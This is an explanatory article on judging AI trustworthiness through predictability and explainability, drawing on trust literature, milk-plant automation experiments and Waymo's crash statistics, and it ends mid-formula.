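# How predictability and explainability support judgements of an AI system's trustworthiness

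## What it means to judge an AI system trustworthy

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy for a task when people are justified in relying on it to do that task in stated conditions. A bank that uses a model to score loan applicants, or a hospital that uses one to read scans, can't observe trustworthiness directly. It has to infer it from test results, the system's record in use, what engineers find inside the system, or the explanations that come with its answers. Much of the argument concerns two qualities that seem to help with this inference. Predictability is how well someone can tell in advance where the system will succeed and fail. Explainability is how far someone can get a correct account of why the system produces its outputs.

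Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and standards bodies do not all mean the same thing by "trustworthy AI". *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that some writers treat trustworthiness as an objective attribute of the system and others as something an observer perceives in it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) calls these actual and perceived trustworthiness, and points out that either can exist without the other. Engineers can make a system safe and accurate without making people see it as trustworthy.

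Trust also differs from reliance. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) treats trust as an attitude of the user and reliance as an action, such as following a piece of advice. People often show one without the other. According to Everett and colleagues, some people report trusting a system but never use it, while others call it untrustworthy but still change their minds on its advice.

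### Trust, contracts and warrant

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) starts from a basic definition of trust between people. One person trusts another when she expects him to look after her interests and accepts that she could be harmed if he doesn't. People trust in order to anticipate what others will do. Similarly, a person trusts a model when she believes it will do what she is counting on it to do and lets something she cares about depend on that. For example, a loan officer who acts on a credit score may lose money if the score is wrong. Trust would not be involved if she already knew the answer or if a wrong score harmed nobody.

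This condition rules out most of the seven datasets that Jacovi and colleagues examined, all of which researchers use to study explanations of language software. They looked for tasks that take a person real effort (at least a few minutes of reading) and where a wrong answer would do some harm, and only two or three datasets qualified. In their view, an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

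Trust also has to be trust in a system to do something specific. The paper calls the behaviour the user is counting on a contract, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Being accurate is one contract and keeping the user's data private is another. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. The contract includes the context. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with rare features, so whether it "classifies samples correctly" depends on which samples are meant. Robert Hoffman, a researcher whom the paper quotes, trusts his word processor with simple documents but is just as confident that it will crash on long ones, so he has no single level of trust in it. Evidence can settle whether a system is trustworthy only if the question specifies what the system is trusted to do and in what context.

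People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, or trust a deserving one for a bad reason. Trust is warranted, in the paper's sense, when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if someone changed what the system can do. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. A well-funded developer may produce both a good interface and a good model, so the two tend to go together. But if an engineer broke the model without changing the interface, the user would trust it as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

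Researchers can test how much of people's trust in a system is warranted by measuring that trust, making the system worse (or swapping in one that is always right), and then measuring again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The same reasoning applies to distrust, which is useful when the system cannot keep the contract. Jacovi and colleagues concede that methods for evaluating whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped.

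### The features people look for

The usual list of features that make someone trustworthy comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, reviewed earlier work and settled on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the trusted person wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable. Each feature can be missing while the others are present, as in their example of a junior employee choosing a mentor. A brilliant and honest manager with no attachment to the employee might report a mistake the employee had admitted, if that helped the company. A kind manager who doesn't know how the firm works could wreck the employee's career by telling the wrong people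 about the mistake.

Researchers on automation have adapted the list to machines. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, adopt a version in which ability becomes performance (what the automation does), integrity becomes process (how it operates) and benevolence becomes purpose (why someone developed it). Purpose does not fully capture benevolence, because a system's behaviour can differ from its developer's purpose. Propensity, meaning what the system tends to do when it could do otherwise, is more useful for judging the system itself.

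| Feature | What it is | What it varies with |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ability to do a given task correctly and safely in given conditions | Task and conditions |
| Propensity | What the system tends to do when it could do otherwise | The situation |
| Predictability | How well a predictor can tell in advance where the system will succeed or fail | The predictor, and what the predictor knows |
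| Explainability | How far an audience can get a correct account of why the system produces its outputs | The audience |

Competence and propensity are properties of the system alone, whereas predictability and explainability also depend on the person observing it. A program may be predictable to its developer and baffling to a customer, and a short list of medical decision rules explains little to a reader who knows no medicine. Mayer and colleagues define all of their own features by what the trusting person believes, so their model describes perceived trustworthiness, and that perception may be wrong.

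Jacovi and colleagues deliberately leave out propensity, arguing that a machine has no intent of its own and that the developer's intent shows up in what the model is capable of. That is reasonable for a credit scorer, which applies one fixed procedure to each applicant, but less so for a system that could handle a request carefully or carelessly, because proof that it can keep the contract doesn't show that it will.

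Some lists of these features include predictability, but Mayer and colleagues deliberately leave it out. They observe that a boss who always "shoots the messenger" is perfectly predictable, and that nobody brings him bad news for that reason. So predictability cannot be a reason for trust by itself. It helps people judge where to rely on a system and where to avoid it, and for that purpose knowing where the system will fail is nearly as useful as knowing where it will succeed.

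Some definitions of trustworthiness require that observers be able to check for it. ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international technical standard quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026), defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (Purves, Sturm and Madock, 2024) likewise requires a trustworthy system to publicly provide evidence of its competence and of its responsiveness to the morally important facts. Regulators have good reason to demand this, since a system they cannot verify is of little use to them, however good it is. But if having good evidence is part of being trustworthy, then finding that evidence confirms trustworthiness partly by definition, and it becomes unclear what else the evidence is meant to show. It is clearer to define trustworthiness by what the system will do and to treat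 verification as a way of finding that out.

### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI. Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that, on any account of trust, the person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it competent and is vulnerable to it. AI can meet those conditions, but genuine trust between people also requires the trusted party to act from goodwill or from a commitment to the relationship, so that failure can amount to betrayal. A machine has no goodwill and bears no responsibility. People may rely on it, as they rely on a chair, but Ryan worries that the word "trust" lets the companies behind the machine avoid their responsibility.

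Hatherley makes a similar argument about medical AI, starting from the motives that matter in trust between people. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reply in *Trust does not need to be human* that people can trust such systems, provided one does not assume that trust describes relations between humans. Ferrario (2025) found it "somewhat disheartening" that the field was still having this debate.

Ryan may well be right about the word "trust", but relying on a machine needs justification as much as trusting one does. A passenger in a driverless car needs the same evidence that it will stop at the crossing whether philosophers call her attitude trust or reliance. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024) rejects morally trustworthy AI as a goal but holds that people can match their reliance to what a system can do, provided someone tells them how reliable it is.

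### Evidence from outside and from inside

Black-box evidence comes only from a system's inputs and outputs. It includes test scores, accident records and the text of the system's answers. White-box evidence comes from the system's internals, which in a neural network include the weights (the numbers it learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input) and the gradients (how much the output would change if a weight or activation changed slightly).

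Jacovi and colleagues similarly distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust is based on behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses, while intrinsic trust is based on the reasoning process, as when the doctor cites respectable studies for her advice. For intrinsic trust, the user must understand how the model really reaches its decisions, and that process must match what the user already thinks good reasoning looks like. For example, a user who believes that the number of commas in a text has no bearing on its meaning gains some reason to trust a model on learning that it ignores commas. A user who has no idea what good reasoning would be for the task can't judge even a fully transparent model in this way.

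Black-box evidence mostly supports extrinsic trust, and white-box evidence mostly supports intrinsic trust, but the match is imperfect. When a chatbot writes out reasons for its answer, those reasons are black-box evidence because they are also output, even though they are presented as describing its internal workings. When an expert examines a model's internals and tells a patient that it is sound, the expert has white-box evidence, but the patient has only the expert's word, which the paper counts as a basis for extrinsic trust.

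Extrinsic trust is trust in an evaluation. For test data to support it, the data must represent the cases that matter, conditions must not change much after testing, and the score must measure whether the system fulfils the contract. The last condition is easy to fail. For example, several formal measures of fairness exist, but no system can satisfy all of them at once, and none captures everything people mean by the word. Intrinsic trust is vulnerable because it requires the user to understand the model's *true* process. An explanation is called faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, but an unfaithful explanation can sound just as convincing.

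Researchers disagree about whether outside evidence alone can ever be enough to judge an AI system trustworthy. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) describes one such disagreement. Baron claims that a sound inductive basis can justify trusting a system nobody can explain, while Fan replies that opacity disqualifies such systems. Robertson thinks Baron's position is stronger than Fan allows.

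### A classifier that is right half the time

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Someone could still be justified in trusting it to be correct.

Suppose a model assesses 200 loan applicants and is right about 90 of the 100 who draw a salary but only 10 of the 100 who are self-employed. A loan officer who knows only its overall accuracy, 50%, can do nothing with that figure. Then someone correctly explains to her that the model treats any month of low income as a sign of trouble, so it misjudges people whose income is irregular. Although the model's accuracy hasn't changed, she can now use it for salaried applicants, where it is right 90% of the time. For the self-employed, she can ignore its answers or, since there are only two possible answers, reverse them and be right 90% of the time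 there too.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is not about its general performance. It depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They go on to say that explanation can in this way *create* a capability. That seems too generous. The model could handle salaried applicants all along, and it still breaks the contract to assess any applicant correctly. What the officer gained was knowledge of which contract it keeps. (A contract to serve both groups equally well it breaks badly, and no explanation repairs that.)

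The officer also didn't strictly need an explanation. A tally of past results by type of employment would have shown her the same split, and according to a footnote in the paper, well-behaved probability estimates from the model can have the same effect. So the example is an argument for predictability, and explanation is one way of getting it. The explanation helps with new kinds of case, such as a salaried applicant who earns most of her money in two annual bonuses. The tally would put her in the safe group, but an officer who knows about the low-income months would expect the model to make a mistake.

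### How much a piece of evidence is worth

All of this evidence can go through one test. How much more probable is the evidence if the system is trustworthy than if it is not? The answer is a number, the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence | trustworthy) / P(evidence | not trustworthy)

P(evidence | trustworthy) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system is trustworthy. The likelihood ratio divides this by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the system is not trustworthy. Multiplying the prior odds (the probability that the system is trustworthy divided by the probability that it is not) by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the ratio is 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it looks.

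In an invented case, a user is 70% confident that a system's answer is right, which is odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. The system then offers an explanation that looks plausible. If explanations look plausible for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, this one multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The new odds are about 2.63, so her confidence should rise to about 72%. Most people would feel much more reassured than that. An *implausible* explanation would be more informative. It accompanies 10% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so it halves the odds, and her confidence should fall to about 54%.

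The ratio's denominator, the probability that an untrustworthy system passes the test, matters more than the numerator, but people tend to forget it. Jacovi and colleagues describe an ideal evaluation as one that a system can pass only if it is capable of keeping the contract. The denominator would then be zero, and a single pass would show that the system is trustworthy. Real tests provide weaker evidence. If every trustworthy system passes but so does one in five untrustworthy systems, the ratio is 5, and a pass raises a 70% belief that the system is trustworthy to 92%.

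A polished interface can do well on this test without warranting trust. If 80% of trustworthy systems have one and only 40% of the others do, the ratio is 2, which makes the interface better evidence than the plausible explanation above. But that ratio holds only while good developers are the ones who spend money on design. Once bad developers learn that polish wins customers, they buy it too, and the ratio falls towards 1. To guard against deception, Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry favour signals that are expensive to display. This would keep the ratio high by keeping down the share of untrustworthy systems that display them.

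### Ranking, calibration and shift

Predictions of where a system will fail also need a score. A common one is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For the half-right loan model, a predictor who knows only whether each applicant is salaried scores 0.90, while one who knows only the model's overall accuracy scores 0.5.

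Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases to which a calibrated predictor gives a 70% chance of success, about 70% succeed. It is separate from ranking. A predictor who says "50%" for every loan applicant is perfectly calibrated and no help at all. One who says "51%" for the salaried and "49%" for the self-employed ranks the cases as well as anyone could on that information, and her probabilities are badly off. (Writers on trust also speak of "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what the system deserves.)

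Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it receives in use, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. It can make an accurate test result a poor guide to performance in use, even if the system hasn't changed. If nine in ten applicants in the loan model's test had been salaried, it would have scored 82%. The same model would be right only 18% of the time in a town where nine in ten applicants are self-employed.

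## How operators of a simulated milk plant came to trust its automation

People usually have to infer a machine's competence from something easier to observe, such as how consistently it behaves. Psychologists have several theories about how people infer one quality from another, and they tested some of them on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Volunteers ran the plant with the help of an automatic pump, which the researchers sometimes made faulty. Lee and Moray (1992) reported one of these experiments, and Muir and Moray (1996) reported two more in *Trust in automation. Part II*. Jieun Lee (2020) later rebuilt the simulation, repeated Muir and Moray's procedure and described the task in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*.

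### The plant and its faults

Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius is pasteurised and goes to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the first vat. The operator's score is the share of pumped milk that is pasteurised. Operators also have to keep about 500 litres in the first vat, because the plant shuts down if that vat runs dry.

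Operators control the heating by hand. They can type in a target flow rate for the pump or switch it to automatic mode, in which the system sets the target to match the milk coming in.

After at least eight training sessions, each operator in the replication ran nine versions of the plant four times each. In some versions the pump delivered exactly the flow requested. In others it delivered 10% more (a constant error) or varied randomly around the request with a standard deviation of 2% (a variable error). The flow-rate display was accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong in the same way, and the nine versions covered every combination of pump and display. The operators knew that equipment problems might occur but not which ones.

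After every run, the operators rated the pump on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely high". They rated its predictability (how far they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment), its dependability (how far they could count on it to do its job) and their faith in it (how well it would cope with other states of the system in future). They also rated its competence (whether it produced the requested flow), its responsibility (whether it did what it was designed for and maintained the volume of milk) and their overall trust in it.

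### Which quality should come first

The theory behind these questions began as a theory of trust between people. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed in 1985 that a person first notices that a partner behaves consistently. As the relationship grows and there is more to lose, she takes this consistency as evidence that he has a dependable character. Eventually his predictability and dependability together support faith in him, which extends to situations where their past together gives her no evidence.

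Barber had divided trust into three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that people in skilled roles will be technically competent, and that people with a duty to others will put those others' interests first. Muir combined Barber's theory with Rempel's in a grid, where each expectation can rest on predictable acts, a dependable nature or faith. She predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would grow in Rempel's order. An operator would first see that the pump behaved consistently, then conclude that he could rely on it as a whole, and finally expect it to work under untested conditions.

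The grid is weak where technical competence meets predictability. Muir's example of the expectation there is only that the other party's behaviour is predictable, which doesn't establish competence, because a pump that always delivers 10% too much is predictable but does its job badly.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) bases trust on performance, process and purpose, the machine versions of Mayer's three features. Jieun Lee matches performance with predictability, process with dependability and purpose with faith. The match is loose, since an operator can depend on a pump without knowing how it works. Lee and See describe all three as types of information people need to keep their trust at the right level. Any of them can be evidence for another. A good record suggests a sound process, and someone who understands the process can work out how the machine will perform in new conditions.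 The theory doesn't require people to start with performance, so a different order at the milk plant can't refute it.

### The order in the ratings

Muir and Moray looked at which rating best predicted operators' overall trust at successive stages of their experience. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability and finally predictability, the reverse of Muir's order, which they had expected.

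A new operator has seen almost nothing of how the pump behaves, so any trust he has in it must come from his general expectations of such machines. He needs to see many runs before he can judge how predictable the pump is.

However, a repeat of the experiment did not reproduce the reversed order. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) found that dependability, not faith, was the best predictor of overall trust, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry for *Trust in automation. Part II*. Jieun Lee gives figures for nine operators, having excluded three who let the vat run dry. Across the four stages she examined, dependability accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in overall trust, predictability for 42% to 83%, and faith for 26% to 69%.

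Neither result is strong evidence about how one quality supports another. Both come from only nine people, and at two of the four stages their ratings of predictability and dependability were so closely correlated that the analysis could not properly separate them. Also, asking whether you can count on the pump to do its job is nearly the same as asking whether you trust it, so it is unsurprising that the answers agree.

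The results for competence also differed between the original experiment and the replication. Muir and Moray's operators based their trust mainly on how competent the pump seemed. In the replication, responsibility was the better predictor, accounting for 76% of the variation in trust, against 62% for competence. But the responsibility question was about whether the pump maintained the volume of milk, so it also measured competence, judged by the state of the plant instead of the flow through the pump. None of the questions measured propensity, which a pump hardly has because it can't do otherwise.

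Explainability plays only a small part in this work. In another of Jieun Lee's experiments, with engineering students, dependability again predicted trust best at most stages, but faith became the best predictor when the students felt that they understood how all the subsystems worked. That makes sense if understanding a machine justifies expectations about conditions it has not yet met, although people can feel that they understand a machine when they don't.

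### A pump that is always wrong by the same amount

Suppose an operator wants a flow of 50 litres a second. If he sets the pump with the constant error to 50, it delivers 55. Once he knows this, he can set it to 50/1.1, or about 45.5, and get exactly 50. He can't correct the variable error this way. If he sets the pump with that error to 50, he gets 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 litre a second, and no other setting would do better.

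Statisticians measure this with the mean squared error, which is the square of the average error plus the variance (the spread around the average):

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance

The mean squared error is 5² + 0 = 25 for the pump with the constant error and 0 + 1² = 1 for the pump with the variable error. The pump with the constant error is therefore much worse before the operator corrects for it. After the correction, its mean squared error falls to 0, while the other pump's stays at 1.

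The operator has to diagnose the fault correctly before he compensates for it. If he asks for 50 and the display reads 55, the pump may be delivering too much, or the pump may be fine and the display 10% too high. If the display is wrong and he cuts his request to 45.5, the display will read 50 but the plant will get 9% too little milk. He could discover the mistake by watching the level in the vat. In the replication, nine of the twelve operators realised that something was wrong but couldn't tell pump errors from display errors.

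Consistency is therefore a poor test of competence. If an operator makes the same request ten times and gets the same flow each time, the pump may be sound or may always deliver 10% too much. Either pump would certainly produce this result, so the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is 1. The result is good evidence against a variable error, but to rule out a constant one, the operator has to test competence directly by comparing the flow with the request.

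Averaging Jieun Lee's figures over the three kinds of display shows how her operators fared with each pump:

| Pump | Overall trust (0–100) | Score (%) | Time in automatic mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 80.3 | 95.1 | 64.1 |
| Constant error | 76.3 | 90.8 | 63.4 |
| Variable error | 80.3 | 94.9 | 64.1 |

The correctable fault did the most damage, partly because it was bigger. Its 10% error was five times the standard deviation of the variable error, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a fault's size from the effect of its kind. The operators also spent most of their time in automatic mode, where they did not enter a target and so had nothing to correct.

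Muir and Moray's operators used automatic mode only 12% of the time. Their trust grew from run to run when the pump worked properly or had a constant error, but not when the error was variable. In the replication, trust grew when the pump worked properly or had a variable error, but not when the error was constant. One explanation is that the earlier operators, working mostly by hand, learned to correct for the constant error, while the later ones mostly did not correct it. Neither experiment tested this, but it fits fairly well with Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, in which trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and partly recovered while the fault continued.

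Because the faulty pump's error is predictable, the pump and the operator can together deliver the right amount of milk, provided that he knows the size of the error, can adjust the target and remembers to do so. The pump is still not competent on its own, and without his correction the plant gets 10% too much milk again. His correction works only while the error stays the same. If an engineer repaired the pump overnight without telling anyone, the operator's usual correction would leave the plant short of milk the next morning.

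### How trust formed and how it should have formed

The operators Muir and Moray studied trusted the automation less after any sign of incompetence, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators who distrusted one function of a component also came to distrust another function of the same component, but not independent components. Much of this is sensible, because a harmless fault can be an early sign of a harmful one, and two functions of one component may well share a cause of failure.

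Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated to what the machine can do. It should also have resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and specificity, so that people can trust one function and distrust another. Muir and Moray's operators distinguished well between components, but less well between functions of the same component.

The researchers introduced faults in the pump and measured trust again, in effect testing how much of the trust was warranted. The original operators reacted to the pump's faults. In the replication, these faults made no significant difference to overall trust, although with nine people a real effect could easily go unnoticed. Faults in the display did lower trust, which averaged 83 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly varying one. The operators in the replication seem to have reacted more to visible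 faults than to the pump's effect on the milk.

Trust also affects what evidence people collect. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, and John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that they checked untrusted controllers more often. An operator who trusts a pump too much will therefore be slow to notice that the trust is misplaced. If operators distrust it and switch to manual control, they stop seeing how well automatic mode works, so their distrust may outlast the fault.

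Muir and Moray reported a high correlation between trust and use of the automation. In the replication the correlation was only 0.31, so trust explained about a tenth of the variation in use. John Lee explained 61% to 87% of the variation in his own experiments, but only by also including operators' confidence in their manual skill and their individual biases. Confidence matters because operators may use a machine they distrust if they think they would do even worse by hand.

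Even a perfect correlation would not show that people relied on the machine at the right times. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke. In that experiment, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but barely affected their willingness to take its advice.

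The same gap appears with current AI systems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Under the definition it uses, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings do not show whether this happens. Their review does not separate predictability, dependability and faith, so it does not show which matters most to users of current AI. But their point about ratings also applies to the milk plant. Three of the nine operators in the replication used only automatic mode and three used only manual control, so pump faults did not change how much these six relied on automatic control.

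## Driverless cars: the overall record and the single journey

People can judge a milk pump by watching it for a few hours, because a faulty pump malfunctions on every run. Fatal car crashes are far too rare for people to judge a driverless car this way. Motor vehicle crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Even a driverless car ten times as deadly as the average human driver would probably never kill anyone in its working life, so evidence about fatal crashes has to come from whole fleets over very long distances.

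Besides the fleet's crash rate, a passenger wants to know whether the car will cope with tonight's trip over a foggy hill. A fleet can have an excellent record overall and still do badly on foggy hills.

### How many miles without a death are enough

Suppose that on every mile a car has the same small probability p of a fatal failure, whatever happened on the other miles. It gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − p, and through n miles with probability (1 − p)^n. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, how large could p be before such a clean record became surprising? By convention, "surprising" means a probability of 5%:

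(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p were higher than 3/n, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, its developer needs about 275 million miles of driving without a death (3/0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Less serious harms are much easier to test because they are more common. To show that the car causes no more than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million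 miles, the developer needs 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

The calculation is older than driverless cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complains that Kalra and Paddock do not mention the earlier aerospace work by Butler and Finelli or by Littlewood and Strigini. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman calls Kalra and Paddock's paper dated and points to later work on the limits of such calculations.

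Over 275 million miles, a car that matched the human rate would cause three deaths on average, and would cause none with probability 5%. The "95% confidence" comes from this 5%, and is not a 95% probability that the car is at least as safe as people. A car half as deadly as human drivers would cause no deaths with probability 22%, and a car twice as deadly with probability 0.25%. The clean record is therefore 90 times as probable if the car is half as deadly as if it is twice as deadly, but only about 4.5 times as probable as if it matches people. These likelihood ratios make the record strong evidence that the car is not much more dangerous than a human driver, but only moderate evidence that it is safer.

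The required distance is 275 million miles only if there are no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If a car is 20% less deadly than human drivers, its developer needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this. For a 5% improvement, the developer needs 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling their cars. They added that the human death rate keeps changing, having fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

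### Waymo's record to June 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge driverless cars' safety accurately until a great many of them were on the roads. That has turned out to be roughly right. The best evidence now comes from Waymo, Alphabet's commercial driverless taxi service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

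Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties on the same kinds of road, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It publishes the differences as percentages and as numbers of crashes avoided, from which one can work back to approximate counts:

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
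| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Waymo does the analysis, so bias might explain some of them, but it would have to be enormous to explain them all. Waymo must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, it publishes the data behind the comparison, and its researchers have put the method through peer review. Their study of the first 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. Waymo (2026) reported on its blog that the reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 94% by March 2026.

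The most questionable step is an adjustment for unreported crashes. Drivers do not report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that about 32% are missing from the human figures and raises the human rate to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

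The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so the figures don't show how many of the 88 its cars caused. In head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the count was 9 against 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

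Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference from human drivers in fatal crashes, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries. Its total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure requires miles without a death. Waymo had about three crashes in its top category, so at most three were fatal, unless a fatal one is among those for which it could not obtain a police report. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected over the same distance. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three crashes was fatal, and about 2.9 if all were.

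Even the comparison with 1.09 is rough, because that rate covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Still, a car that avoids nearly all serious crashes is likely to be better than human drivers at avoiding fatal ones. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it is weaker than a count of deaths, because the software could avoid the ordinary causes of fatal crashes and still have a rare failure of its own that no reconstruction of human crashes would include.

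### What the mileage figures assume

The rule of three assumes that every mile is independent and has the same probability p of a fatal crash. But the cars in a fleet run the same software, so one fault can affect many of them on the same day. Suppose a bad update would cause ten fatal crashes before engineers could withdraw it. A record of n miles without a fatal crash then puts an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of such updates, but a bound of only 30/n on the rate of fatal crashes. The fleet would need ten times as many miles without a fatal crash to lower the second bound to 3/n.

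p also has to stay the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. It pools the miles from all its releases, on the grounds that researchers do this with other safety technologies and that smaller samples give less statistical power. Pooling is a fair way to describe what the service has done so far, but it gives weaker evidence about a version released last week. Human drivers on Waymo's streets would have about one serious crash in 5 million miles, so a new version no better than people would have about a 35% chance of covering that distance without one.

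The new version needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash, by the rule of three. Waymo's fleet added some 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so it could drive 14 million in about a month. The equivalent check for deaths would take well over a year, and by then the software would have changed again. Waymo bases its claim to be safe enough on a safety case rather than on the crash comparison. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that engineers prepare before releasing the software.

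The roads have to stay the same too. Human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles on Waymo's streets in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix, so the difficulty can vary a great deal between cities. None of the cities in the data gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Driving in a snowy town that Waymo has not mapped would be a distribution shift, so the record has little bearing on it.

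The bound is much weaker for unusual conditions than for the whole record, even when the record includes them. If a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death and 1% of those miles were in fog, it has driven 2.75 million foggy miles. The upper bound for fog is therefore 3 divided by 2.75 million, or 109 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if the fleet were thirty times as deadly in fog as the average human driver is overall, it would have about a 40% chance of covering those foggy miles without a death. The record gives no bound for conditions that never came up.

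### Six cars with the same average

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, use six imaginary driverless cars to show what an average can hide. Each car completes 62.5% of its journeys successfully, but the cars differ in how their success varies with bends and fog. Car A's success depends mainly on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. The success of cars C and D depends on both. Cars E and F follow no simple pattern in either feature, if they follow any pattern at all.

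The 62.5% alone gives no reason to prefer one car to another. With a map and a weather forecast, however, an owner can use car A only on straight roads. She is in the same position as the loan officer who learned which applicants her model misjudged. She can only avoid the journeys on which the car fails, whereas the milk plant's operators could correct a constant error.

The passenger needs to predict whether the car will arrive safely. Zhou and colleagues call an outcome like this validity, and they stress that nobody needs to predict every turn and use of the brakes. They treat the passenger as part of the situation. For example, a winding shortcut might suit one person but make another, who has just eaten a heavy dinner, feel sick.

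### How to measure unpredictability

The score v measures how well a journey turned out, and expected validity is the average of v over all the journeys, systems and users in question. If v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, expected validity is the success rate.

Unpredictability is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a stated family can reach. With the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, the definition is

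Q = min over f in F of E[(f(journey) − v)²]

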